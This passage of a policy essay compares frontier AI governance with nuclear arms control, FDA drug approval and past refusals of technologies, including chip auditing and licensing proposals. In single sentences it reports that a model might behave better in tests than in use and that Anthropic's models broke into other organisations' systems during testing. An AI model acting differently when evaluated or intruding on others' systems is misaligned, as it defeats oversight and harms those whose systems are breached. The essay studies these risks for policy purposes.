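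The campaign cannot have been enough by itself, because major agreements came only after Gorbachev took power, when it was already fading. But Reagan's remark to his secretary of state is good evidence that he felt the pressure. The campaign seems to have made Reagan more willing to negotiate, and Gorbachev was a Soviet leader he could negotiate with.

### How similar is AI?

The US government developed the first nuclear weapons, while private companies developed frontier AI with private money. In 1946 Congress only had to keep what the government already owned. To bring frontier AI under government ownership, it would have to take valuable property from some of the world's richest companies. The 1954 system, in which companies own reactors but need a licence, is a more realistic model for AI.

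AI also has far more civilian value than a bomb. The General Advisory Committee could recommend giving up the hydrogen bomb partly because the weapon had "no known or foreseen nonmilitary applications". Giving up advanced AI might mean giving up new medicines. Nuclear power is again the closer comparison, and the public has sometimes refused it despite its usefulness, as Austrians did in a 1978 referendum.

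The comparison is most encouraging when it comes to controlling supplies. Just as a bomb needs fissile material, a frontier model needs huge numbers of advanced chips. Belfield notes that each of the sensitive nuclear goods under export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. This makes chips easier to control, at least for now. If developers learn to train powerful models with far fewer chips, or to spread training across many small sites, the advantage will shrink. A thief can also copy a finished model, which is impossible with plutonium.

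It is harder to judge whether inspection would work for AI. Atmospheric nuclear tests could be detected from their fallout, but training a model leaves no similar trace. A large data centre is easy to find because it uses so much electricity, but it is hard to tell from outside whether its chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Underground nuclear tests were also hard to verify, which is why the 1963 treaty had to leave them out. Belfield describes one possible solution, in which auditors send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't respond in time, it may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditors would learn whether the chip was in use without seeing what it was computing.

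### An atomic agency for AI?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman and two colleagues wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. The agency they proposed would cover only projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. It would inspect these projects, test whether they met safety standards, and restrict their deployment.

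This would be much stronger than the real IAEA, which can inspect a reactor and report a violation but cannot order a country to shut the reactor down. OpenAI also said that decisions about the most powerful systems need "strong public oversight", but admitted it did not yet know how to let people around the world make them.

Belfield's version would grow out of the government institutes that already test AI models. His International AI Agency would check that each country properly regulates its developers. Under a second agreement, only countries the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. This would give countries a reason to cooperate, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offers civilian nuclear technology to countries that give up nuclear weapons. To enforce the import rule, each chip would have a unique identity in a registry, and auditors would randomly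 check that chips were where their owners said they were.

The history of nuclear weapons gives some reason for hope, since nine countries have them today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. But the 1968 treaty let the five countries that already had the bomb keep it in return for a vague promise to negotiate disarmament. A similar treaty for AI could stop new countries from joining the race while leaving the United States and China, which are furthest ahead, free to continue. Restricting chip imports would also do little to restrain a country that could make its own.

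The test ban is a better model for the leading countries. It bound the two superpowers themselves, and neither had to trust the other because each could check the other's compliance from its own territory. An equivalent for AI would have to begin with what the United States and China can verify about each other's data centres, and would probably leave out anything they cannot verify.

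## What does the approval of medicines show?

Medicines resemble AI more than nuclear weapons do in that private companies develop them with their own money and hope to sell them to millions of people. But an American drug company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it tests a new drug on people, and again before it sells the drug. Shibu (2026), in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, called for a similar system for AI in October 2026.

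### Two disasters

In the early 1930s, an American company could sell a new medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. According to the FDA, a bill to replace the old law sat in Congress for five years. In 1937, a Tennessee company made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early drug against bacterial infections, so that children could take it easily. The company dissolved the drug in a chemical relative of antifreeze and never tested the mixture for safety. The mixture killed 107 people, many of them children, according to the FDA.

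Nearly all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists went looking for the bottles. They recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons, and the remaining six caused all the deaths. The agency could seize the product only because the label was wrong. The company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, but it contained none.

The following year, Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. *Elixirs, diluents* describes how this turned the FDA from an agency that confiscated bad drugs into one that increasingly evaluated new ones. The agency's power was still limited, because a company could start selling a drug if the FDA had not objected within 60 days.

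In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), received an application to sell the sedative thalidomide. Canada and 20 countries in Europe and Africa had already approved it, according to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*. Kelsey thought the evidence of safety was too weak. She kept asking for more, and each request restarted the FDA's 60-day review period. She still had not approved the drug in late 1961, when doctors abroad linked it to severe birth defects. The FDA estimates that it harmed more than 10,000 children in 46 countries.

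Kelsey could block the sale of thalidomide but not its testing. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that about 20,000 Americans took the drug in an unregulated clinical trial. The FDA links 17 births of deformed infants in the United States to thalidomide.

Newspapers told Kelsey's story in July 1962, and in October both houses of Congress unanimously passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, using well-controlled studies in people who had given informed consent. The FDA also had to approve a drug before it went on sale, whereas previously a company could sell a drug if the FDA did not object. New rules also required companies to seek clearance before testing drugs on people.

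The best-known part of the law, the requirement to prove that a drug is effective, would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. The part that addressed the disaster was control over testing. It also took a disaster to get each law through Congress, and waiting for one is a poor way to prepare for a disaster that nobody could repair.

### From laboratory to pharmacy

A company begins with laboratory and animal tests. It then sends the FDA the results, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the first human study. The FDA's *Step 3* explains that reviewers have 30 days to respond. They can impose a "clinical hold" if the study would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk, though they rarely do and more often suggest improvements. An ethics board at the hospital or research institution must also approve the plan.

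Human testing has three phases. Phase 1 mainly tests for safe doses and side effects, phase 2 checks for early signs that the drug works, and phase 3 tests whether it benefits patients. The sizes and lengths below come from the FDA, and the success rates from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, which covers 2014 to 2023.

| Stage | People | Usual length | Drugs that pass |
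|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | 47% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 28% |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 55% |
| Marketing decision | No new trial | About a year | 92% |

Multiplying the four rates gives about 6.7%, so roughly one drug in 15 that enters human testing reaches the market.

To sell a drug, a company submits a large dossier of results to the FDA, which decides whether to approve the drug for particular uses. The agency then watches for side effects, and it can change the label, demand more studies or take the drug off the market. This monitoring after approval is weaker than the earlier stages. *An FDA for AI* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

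Ezell and Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, call this system "approval regulation", in which a regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether the company may continue. Many regulators can demand tests or refuse permission, but combining the two powers gives companies a strong reason to test properly, because they cannot sell their products otherwise. A company with more drugs in development also wants to keep the regulator's trust. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) contrasts this with fines, which large technology companies can budget for.

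### Two kinds of error

A regulator can approve a dangerous product or block a safe one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that companies submit 100 products, of which 10 are dangerous. The regulator blocks 9 of the dangerous products and 18 of the 90 safe ones. Each safe product would do an amount of good B, and each dangerous one would do harm H.

If the regulator approves everything, the total benefit is 90B − 10H. With review it is 72B − H. Review is therefore better if

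72B − H > 90B − 10H

which simplifies to H > 2B. In other words, review pays if a dangerous product does more than twice as much harm as a safe one does good. Testing and delay cost something too, which raises the threshold.

Monitoring after sale further raises the value of H above which review is worthwhile. If the regulator could always withdraw a dangerous product after it had done a tenth of its harm, that threshold would be 20B. Good monitoring can therefore replace some testing before sale for products whose harm appears gradually.

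This does not work for a catastrophe, because society may not survive to withdraw the product. Suppose a dangerous product does 1,000 times as much harm as a safe one does good. Review now gives 72B − 1,000B, a loss of 928B. That is far better than approving everything, which loses 9,910B, but worse than banning all 100 products, which loses nothing. To do better than a ban while still approving 72 safe products, the regulator would have to approve fewer than 0.072 dangerous ones on average, which means catching more than 99.2% of them instead of 90%.

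The regulator could also become much stricter. If it approved only 30 of the safe products but let through just 0.01 dangerous ones on average, the gain would be 20B. Blocking 60 safe products would be unreasonable for headache pills, but it makes sense here. A reviewer good enough for medicines may be much too lenient for a technology that could cause a catastrophe.

More testing reduces the chance of approving a drug that doesn't work, but it can delay drugs that do. Prasad and Makary (2026) give the standard arithmetic in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. If companies tested 10,000 drugs that did nothing, about 250 (2.5%) would look beneficial by chance in a single trial, but only about 6 (2.5% of 2.5%, or roughly 0.06%) would in two trials. However, each large trial may cost between $30 million and $150 million and can take years.

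The two men, then senior FDA officials, announced in February 2026 that one trial plus other supporting evidence would become the default. They argued that a second trial adds less now that researchers understand much better how drugs work. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former FDA officials had concerns about how the agency made and announced the policy. The change may not last, because the agency's later leadership has moved away from policies that, like this one, were announced in journal articles (RAPS, *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles*).

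### Did the 1962 rules do more harm than good?

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known attack on the 1962 amendments. He found that the number of new drugs introduced in the United States had fallen from roughly 40 a year to about 16, and he estimated from the pattern before 1962 that it would have stayed at about 40 without the new rules. He also thought few of the earlier drugs had been useless, because doctors soon stopped prescribing those that did not work. He estimated that losing good drugs hurt patients as much as a tax of 5% to 10% on everything they spent on medicines.

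Critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962 and also fell in other countries. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that during the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. This suggests that the American rules did reduce the number of new drugs per dollar, but that something else caused much of the decline.

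Peltzman's view of the older drugs has held up less well. The 1962 law made the FDA review drugs it had cleared since 1938 on safety alone. By 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, or about 30%. Peltzman had judged a drug's value largely by how much of it people bought, which is a poor measure if doctors and patients cannot tell whether the drug works. His data also covered less than a decade under the new rules, which is too short to show how many rare disasters the rules prevented.

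Today's figures show that approval is slow, but not that the regulator causes most of the delay. Clinical development took a median of 10 years in 2025, according to IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials for drug makers. *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) reports 9.7 years for 2023 and 8.9 for 2024. Finding enough patients for a trial took over 16 months on average, and companies also lost time between trials. Companies do some trial work only because the FDA requires it, but a careful company would do much of it anyway.

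The success rates are perhaps the best argument for outside review. Companies pay for human trials of drugs they think have a good chance of succeeding, yet about 93% of these drugs never reach the market. The share that succeed has fallen from an earlier benchmark of 10.4% (Chancellor, 2024). Some drugs fail for commercial reasons, but many turn out not to work or to be unsafe. If drug companies are this often wrong about their own products, AI developers could be too.

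### Patients who wanted faster approval

In October 1988, more than a thousand protesters from ACT UP (the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power) and its allies surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland, and the police arrested about 175 of them. They wanted the agency to let people with AIDS take experimental drugs sooner. Almost everyone with the disease died of it, so a patient with a year or two to live had little reason to wait for years of careful trials.

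Besides protesting, ACT UP wrote detailed proposals for changing drug trials. One member, a retired chemist named Iris Long, taught the others how the trials worked. One proposal, the "parallel track", would give a promising drug to patients who couldn't join a trial while the trial continued. Anthony Fauci, who led the government's AIDS research, backed the idea in 1989, and thousands of patients soon received the drug ddI this way. In *Impure Science*, the sociologist Steven Epstein describes how activists who had learned the science won seats on the committees that planned the research.

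The FDA announced faster procedures for life-threatening diseases within weeks of the protest. In 1992 it began to approve some drugs on early signs of benefit, such as a rise in immune cells, before anyone knew whether patients lived longer. ACT UP was only partly responsible for these changes, since the agency had already widened access in 1987 and both the Reagan administration and the drug industry wanted faster approval, but the activists clearly influenced the details.

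Some AIDS activists later had doubts about fast approval, which may mean that patients never find out whether a drug works. In 1994 members of a group that had split from ACT UP asked the FDA not to rush the approval of saquinavir, a new AIDS drug, because the trials were too small to show whether it helped.

Public pressure therefore doesn't always favor caution. People with a disease that AI might cure could reasonably campaign for faster development. The comparison is imperfect, though, because AIDS patients were mostly asking to risk their own lives.

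### Would it work for AI?

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval for AI, but they argue that it depends on conditions that frontier AI did not yet meet in 2024.

The FDA reviews a specific molecule for specific uses, but a general-purpose AI model has no fixed list of uses. Its customers can also retrain it or connect it to other software in ways that make it more dangerous. Requiring approval for every modified version might leave the regulator with thousands of applications, while requiring it for none would mean people could use versions that nobody had tested.

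Drug reviewers also know roughly what to look for, such as liver damage, and can count how often it happens. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular side effect, its true rate is very likely below 1 in 1,000. Nobody can measure the rate of AI catastrophes this way, because there is only one world in which to observe them. Developers can ask experts to attack a model to find dangerous behaviour, but the experts tend to test for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that banks faced before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better in tests than in use.

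This is a serious problem for any rule that requires a company to prove its model safe. It is less serious for narrower questions, such as whether a model can break into a well-defended network. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold in cybersecurity, and an outside examiner could check such a judgement. A regulator could then require stronger security and restricted access without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

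Testing methods may also improve once companies need them. The AI Now Institute cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that we knew little about how drugs worked until a regulator gave companies a reason to find out. If the same is true of AI, good tests could take a very long time to develop unless approval is required first.

Most of a drug's risks fall on the patient, who can refuse to take it. Bystanders to an AI catastrophe can't refuse the risk, so the harm H in the example above has to include harm to them too.

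A failed drug also does little damage while it stays in the laboratory, whereas an AI model can be dangerous before release. Someone might steal it, or it might do harm during testing, as Anthropic's models did when they broke into other organisations' systems. Controlling only sales would leave the same gap that let 20,000 Americans take thalidomide. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) therefore proposes that developers should make a case for safety before they begin development. Belfield would start with a milder requirement, that developers notify the government of planned training runs.

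These proposals are the closest equivalent to permission for human trials, but the regulator would have less evidence. The FDA can review a drug's effects on animals before it allows a human trial, while an AI regulator would have to decide before the model exists. It could examine smaller models, the company's forecasts and its security, and might then need to check again during training and before internal use.

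The FDA also relies heavily on data from the companies it regulates. This works fairly well because the agency knows which trials are taking place, can inspect the results, and depends on doctors and insurers to keep unapproved drugs out of ordinary medicine. AI developers share much less and document their tests inconsistently. Carpenter and Ezell note that American agencies employ over 60,000 bank examiners, and nothing similar exists for AI.

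The FDA also depends on drug companies for money. Since 1992 they have paid it fees, which now cover about two thirds of the cost of its work on human drugs. In return the agency accepted deadlines for its reviews. Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, though the FDA disputed some of their data. An AI regulator funded by a few enormous companies could face even more pressure, so it might be safer to fund it through general taxation or a levy that the companies could not renegotiate.

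Companies could also move to countries with weaker rules. The history of drug regulation is mildly encouraging, since Europe used to regulate drugs less strictly than the United States but later moved towards American standards. However, approving a bad drug mostly harms a country's own patients, whereas allowing a dangerous AI model could harm everyone.

Carpenter and Ezell suggest starting with lighter rules, such as reporting requirements, and learning from them. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable to approval, but also recommends that governments lay the groundwork before applying it to frontier models. Drug regulation developed this way over most of a century. As Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, gradual learning is dangerous if the worst harm comes early and cannot be undone.

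Opponents of approval worry more about delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that holding back a frontier model could be even worse than holding back a medicine, because it might slow progress across the whole economy. In the two-errors example, this means that B, as well as H, may be very large, which is a good reason to set deadlines for decisions.

The United States came close to trying something like this in 2026. In May, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that officials were considering an order that would let companies release AI models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Trump then postponed the signing because he "didn't like certain aspects of it" (Görgen, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, 2026). The order he signed on 2 June set up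 voluntary reviews and explicitly created no licensing requirement (Built In, *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*).

The government soon blocked models anyway, using export controls to bar foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic found this so hard to enforce that it shut the models down for everyone. In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". Londoño dislikes FDA-style approval, but thinks it would at least have given Anthropic a technical standard to meet, published reasons for the decision and a chance to appeal. Instead, the company had to negotiate with the White House in private.

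## When have societies stopped or delayed a technology?

Societies have occasionally refused or delayed a whole technology, rather than one product at a time as drug regulators usually do. In the 1970s, biologists and one American city halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. Congress stopped an American supersonic airliner in 1971. From the late 1990s, European countries kept out most genetically modified (GM) crops. Campaigners in Sweden blocked a test flight for solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. Since 2024, biologists have been trying to prevent anyone from building mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life.

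| | Who wanted to proceed | Who objected | What worked | How long it lasted | What it cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | University biologists, later biotechnology firms | Some of the biologists; residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts | A voluntary pause, then a city's public health powers | About seven months worldwide and six in Cambridge; local rules remain | Delayed experiments |
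| US supersonic airliner | Boeing, airlines, the Nixon administration | Scientists; environmental, labour and consumer groups | Congress cut off the money | The project never restarted | About $1 billion already spent, and thousands of jobs |
| GM crops in Europe | Monsanto and other seed companies | Environmental, consumer, farming and religious groups | Supermarkets dropped GM ingredients; governments blocked approvals | Approvals stopped until 2004; farmers still grow very little | Lost sales and cheaper farming |
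| Harvard's geoengineering test | University researchers | The Saami Council and Swedish environmental groups | An open letter | Postponed in 2021, cancelled in 2024; others continue | Lost evidence about risks |
| Mirror bacteria | A few research groups | Biologists, including some from those groups | A public warning, years before anyone could build one | Since December 2024 | Little so far |

### Recombinant DNA

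In July 1974, eleven American scientists asked colleagues worldwide to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Biologists usually grew such DNA in *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, so an altered strain might spread. The scientists admitted in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

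About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California to decide whether to end the pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed that most of the work should resume, with precautions that matched the estimated danger. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution, ranging from lab coats and a ban on eating in the lab to air locks and compulsory showers. For riskier work, biologists would also use weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments stayed off limits, such as copying DNA from the most dangerous germs.

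*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites Asilomar as evidence that scientists may agree to prohibit some of their own research. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) argues that the organisers wanted to avoid outside regulation, so they kept biological warfare and human genetic engineering off the agenda and presented the rest as a technical problem that only biologists could discuss. Both accounts can be true. The scientists did stop, but stopping was easy because the technique had no practical uses yet, so nobody was losing sales.

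The public became involved in the debate over recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In February 1976 Harvard announced a meeting about "renovating" a laboratory in the classified section of a local newspaper, without mentioning recombinant DNA. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) reports that the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned of the plan through a cover story in another paper. Vellucci enjoyed fighting Harvard and had once proposed paving Harvard Yard for parking. Cambridge could not set national research policy, but it had broad powers to protect public health.

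In July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month halt. Scheffler says it covered all recombinant DNA work, but radical scientists who wanted a wider ban complained at the time, in Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), that it covered only experiments needing the two highest levels of containment. The council later extended the halt by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

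The city also set up a review board of residents. According to a letter from the City of Cambridge (1976), the city manager considered a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens but rejected the idea. The members included a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse. The local news site Cambridge Day reports that they met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, much like a jury. They agreed unanimously that the research should go ahead, with somewhat stricter safeguards than the national ones.

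According to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*, the council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban in February 1977 and then adopted the board's advice 9–0. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) banned the most hazardous class of experiments. It set a fine of only $200 a day, but the health commissioner could also close a laboratory that broke the rules.

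David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, complained to MIT that the city was forbidding work that national rules allowed. Harvard biologists had to borrow space in other laboratories, and one of them, Walter Gilbert, did important experiments at a British biological warfare centre.

Companies came to like the rules. When Gilbert's firm, Biogen, was looking for an American site in 1980, it chose Cambridge partly because the political battle there was over. Biogen then discovered that the city had accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978, and helped write a new one. It accepted inspections and fees but resisted a full permit review every year, because it was about to spend millions on a building. Another firm tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules, and gave up when residents objected. Scheffler counts ninety communities around Boston with such rules by 2024. The area now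 has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. Harvard and MIT probably explain most of that growth, but the rules did not prevent it.

### The supersonic airliner

In 1963 President Kennedy committed the United States to building a supersonic airliner. Boeing won the contract to design it, and the government agreed to pay most of the development cost. Supersonic aircraft create a loud boom that people hear all along the flight path. When the government tested booms over Oklahoma City for six months in 1964, about a quarter of the residents it surveyed said they could never learn to live with them.

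William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967. More than 30 environmental, labour and consumer groups eventually lobbied Congress to end the US supersonic airliner programme. By then Boeing had serious technical problems, costs were rising quickly, and many economists doubted the aircraft would ever make money. In March 1971 the Senate voted 51–46 against further funding. Boeing would not continue with its own money, so the vote ended the project.

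The campaign probably would not have stopped an aircraft that was cheap and worked. But the vote was close and President Nixon wanted to continue the project, so the campaign may well have changed the outcome.

Campaigners in Britain fought Concorde, the Anglo-French rival, with much the same arguments, and lost. A 1962 treaty gave neither country an easy way out, and in 1964 a new British government wanted to cancel the aircraft but decided that leaving would be too expensive. Only two airlines operated Concorde regularly, and it retired in 2003, so the United States seems to have lost little commercially by not building its own. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, and in June 2025 President Trump ordered the aviation regulator to lift the ban.

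### GM crops in Europe

Worldwide sales of GM seed rose from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999. Monsanto, the best-known seller, spent $5 million on one advertising campaign in Europe.

The first large shipments of genetically modified (GM) crops reached Europe in 1996. That year, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with "mad cow disease", after assuring the public for years that beef was safe. The admission made people less willing to believe that a new food was harmless, even though the disease had nothing to do with genetic modification. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM crops rose from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 46% to 65% in France.

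Campaigners pressured shops as well as governments. Between March 1998 and spring 1999, the big supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their products. This was fairly easy because they could buy non-GM soya and maize, and GM food offered shoppers no obvious benefit. In June 1999, five governments said they would block new GM approvals until the European Union had stricter rules. They had enough votes to stop approvals until 2004.

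In 2018 European farmers grew less than 100,000 hectares of GM crops, while American farmers grew more than 70 million. Europe still imports a great deal of GM soya to feed animals, so its refusal of the technology was only partial. Seed companies lost a large market, and European farmers lost the chance to use crops that can reduce spraying and other costs.

### Solar geoengineering

Harvard's SCoPEx project planned to release a small amount of particles from a balloon and measure how they behaved. In 2021 the researchers wanted to test the balloon in northern Sweden without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the indigenous Saami people, joined Swedish environmental groups in demanding that the researchers cancel the flight. The groups feared that geoengineering could have catastrophic effects and would weaken efforts to cut emissions. About a month later, the project's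 advisory committee recommended a delay. Harvard ended the project in March 2024 without ever flying the experiment.

The test itself was harmless, but opponents objected to what it might lead to and to researchers making plans for Saami land without consulting the Saami. Similarly, the city council in Alameda, California, learned from *The New York Times* that scientists were spraying salt particles from an old aircraft carrier to study clouds. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* reports that in May 2024 the council voted unanimously to stop the experiment.

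Private investors have been more willing to continue. Stardust Solutions, a US-Israeli company, has raised $75 million since 2023, according to Hiar (2026) in *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed*. It raised $60 million of this in a single round in October 2025. E&E News' *Global cooling startup raises $60M to test sun-reflecting technology* describes a plan to fly a modified plane about 11 miles up, draw in outside air, and release particles inside the aircraft so that almost nothing escapes. The company hoped to begin in April 2026.

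For years Stardust did not say what its particles were made of. In May 2026 it disclosed that they were tiny specks of silica and released six studies that it planned to submit for peer review. Outsiders still know little about its tests. SRM360's *Stardust*, an entry in a database of outdoor experiments, says the company appears to have carried out some kind of experiment but lists the date, place and status as "undisclosed".

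Meyer (2025) reports in *Stardust Solutions, a Geoengineering Startup, Raises $60 Million* that Stardust's chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, expects its geoengineering technology to be ready by the end of the decade and says the company will not use it until governments authorise it to. The company hopes to earn its money from government contracts, so it has a commercial reason to keep that promise. But the promise covers only use, and the company has already decided on its own to develop the technology.

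The British government's research agency ARIA is also paying for five outdoor experiments. One will expose a few milligrams of mineral dust to the stratosphere and bring all of it back. The Saami Council stopped one project, but research in the field has continued. The University of Chicago's *How One Company Wants to Make Geoengineering Profitable* contrasts Stardust's approach with university research, which is more or less open to public scrutiny. No evidence shows that the protest in Sweden drove the work into private hands, but it did remove one of the more open projects, and the methods that worked against Harvard would probably not work against Stardust.

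Stopping experiments also has a drawback. Governments hesitate to use geoengineering because nobody has shown that it is safe, and showing that requires research.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably could not infect it. It might then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

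In December 2024, 38 scientists described the danger of mirror cells in the journal *Science*. Some of them had been working towards making such cells. They thought building one was at least ten years away, and recommended that nobody try unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. They also asked funders not to pay for such work. Scientists, funders and officials discussed the warning at a conference in Paris in June 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has made a non-binding recommendation for a precautionary moratorium.

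Holding back from creating mirror bacteria has required little sacrifice so far. Chemists can make individual mirror molecules, some of which may be useful as drugs, without creating a living mirror cell, and the scientists wanted that work to continue. Nobody can yet build a mirror bacterium, so it is unclear whether the restraint would last if that became possible.

### Do societies refuse only what is worth little?

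A sceptic could argue that nobody will refuse a technology as valuable as AI, because earlier refusals gave up little or did not last. The supersonic airliner would have lost money, nobody needs mirror bacteria, and biologists resumed most of their experiments within a year. Even Vellucci softened when biotechnology began to bring jobs and taxes. Before a public hearing in 1982, he privately told the head of one company, "I'm going to roast you", and added, "but don't worry I want you here".

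Legislators who think they cannot stop a technology are unlikely to try. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) studied US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, and found that industry witnesses often described AI development as unstoppable. William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA said, "The AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Richard Blumenthal used similar reasoning to dismiss a pause.

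The research group AI Impacts has looked for counterexamples. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would fall on others. It has investigated three:

- **Geoengineering.** It might cost $1–10 billion a year and bring worldwide benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023).
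- **Nuclear power.** Some countries have given up benefits worth billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year by restricting it, on the estimates in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.
- **Human challenge trials.** These deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. They might have brought forward COVID-19 vaccines by more than a month, but researchers ran none until they had tested several vaccines in the usual way.

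These enormous sums are mostly benefits to the world as a whole. A drug company could not have collected the trillions of dollars that an earlier vaccine might have saved, and no country would receive all the benefits of a cooler planet. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls this the biggest reason to doubt its examples. Frontier developers expect to keep a good deal of money, so they are more strongly tempted to go ahead.

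German nuclear power is a better test, because specific companies had a lot to lose. In 2010 the government let them run their reactors for longer, which was expected to earn them around €73 billion in extra profits. After the Fukushima disaster in Japan in 2011, huge protests and the threat of losing state elections led the same government to reverse its decision. Germany shut its last reactors in April 2023, despite the high cost of the phase-out and the rise in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine.

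Countries have also abandoned weapons programmes. Sweden could make a nuclear bomb by the late 1950s but ended its programme in 1968. Its leaders doubted that a small arsenal would protect the country, and going ahead might have split the governing party. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas notes in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that states have pursued or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and dropped most of them.

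Maas has compiled a list of about 160 possible cases of delay or restraint, though he says many need more study. Some look doubtful. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to a view that petrol cars were more masculine, but petrol cars could also travel much further. Others are more convincing. For example, English businesses avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

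Maas also warns that when a country gives up a powerful technology, people later mistakenly assume that it can't have been worth much. If giving up a technology always counts as proof that it had little value, no case could ever show that societies can give up valuable ones.

Different places have made different choices about the same technology. France restricted GM seeds that farmers in Iowa planted widely, though the seeds were about as useful to farmers in both places. Italy banned nuclear power while France built dozens of reactors. The differences in value were too small to explain these choices, so politics must have mattered a great deal. Still, neither technology offered both profit and military power on the scale that frontier AI does, which probably makes AI much harder to refuse.

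### Does frontier AI meet the conditions for refusal?

Successes alone are a poor guide to what makes refusal work. Historians write about the campaign that stopped an airliner and tend to forget the dozens that stopped nothing, which makes campaigning look more effective than it is. Maas describes a bias in the other direction, which is that people also forget technologies nobody built. Without a full list of attempts, we cannot say how often they succeed, but we can check whether a condition that helped in one place was also present where a campaign failed.

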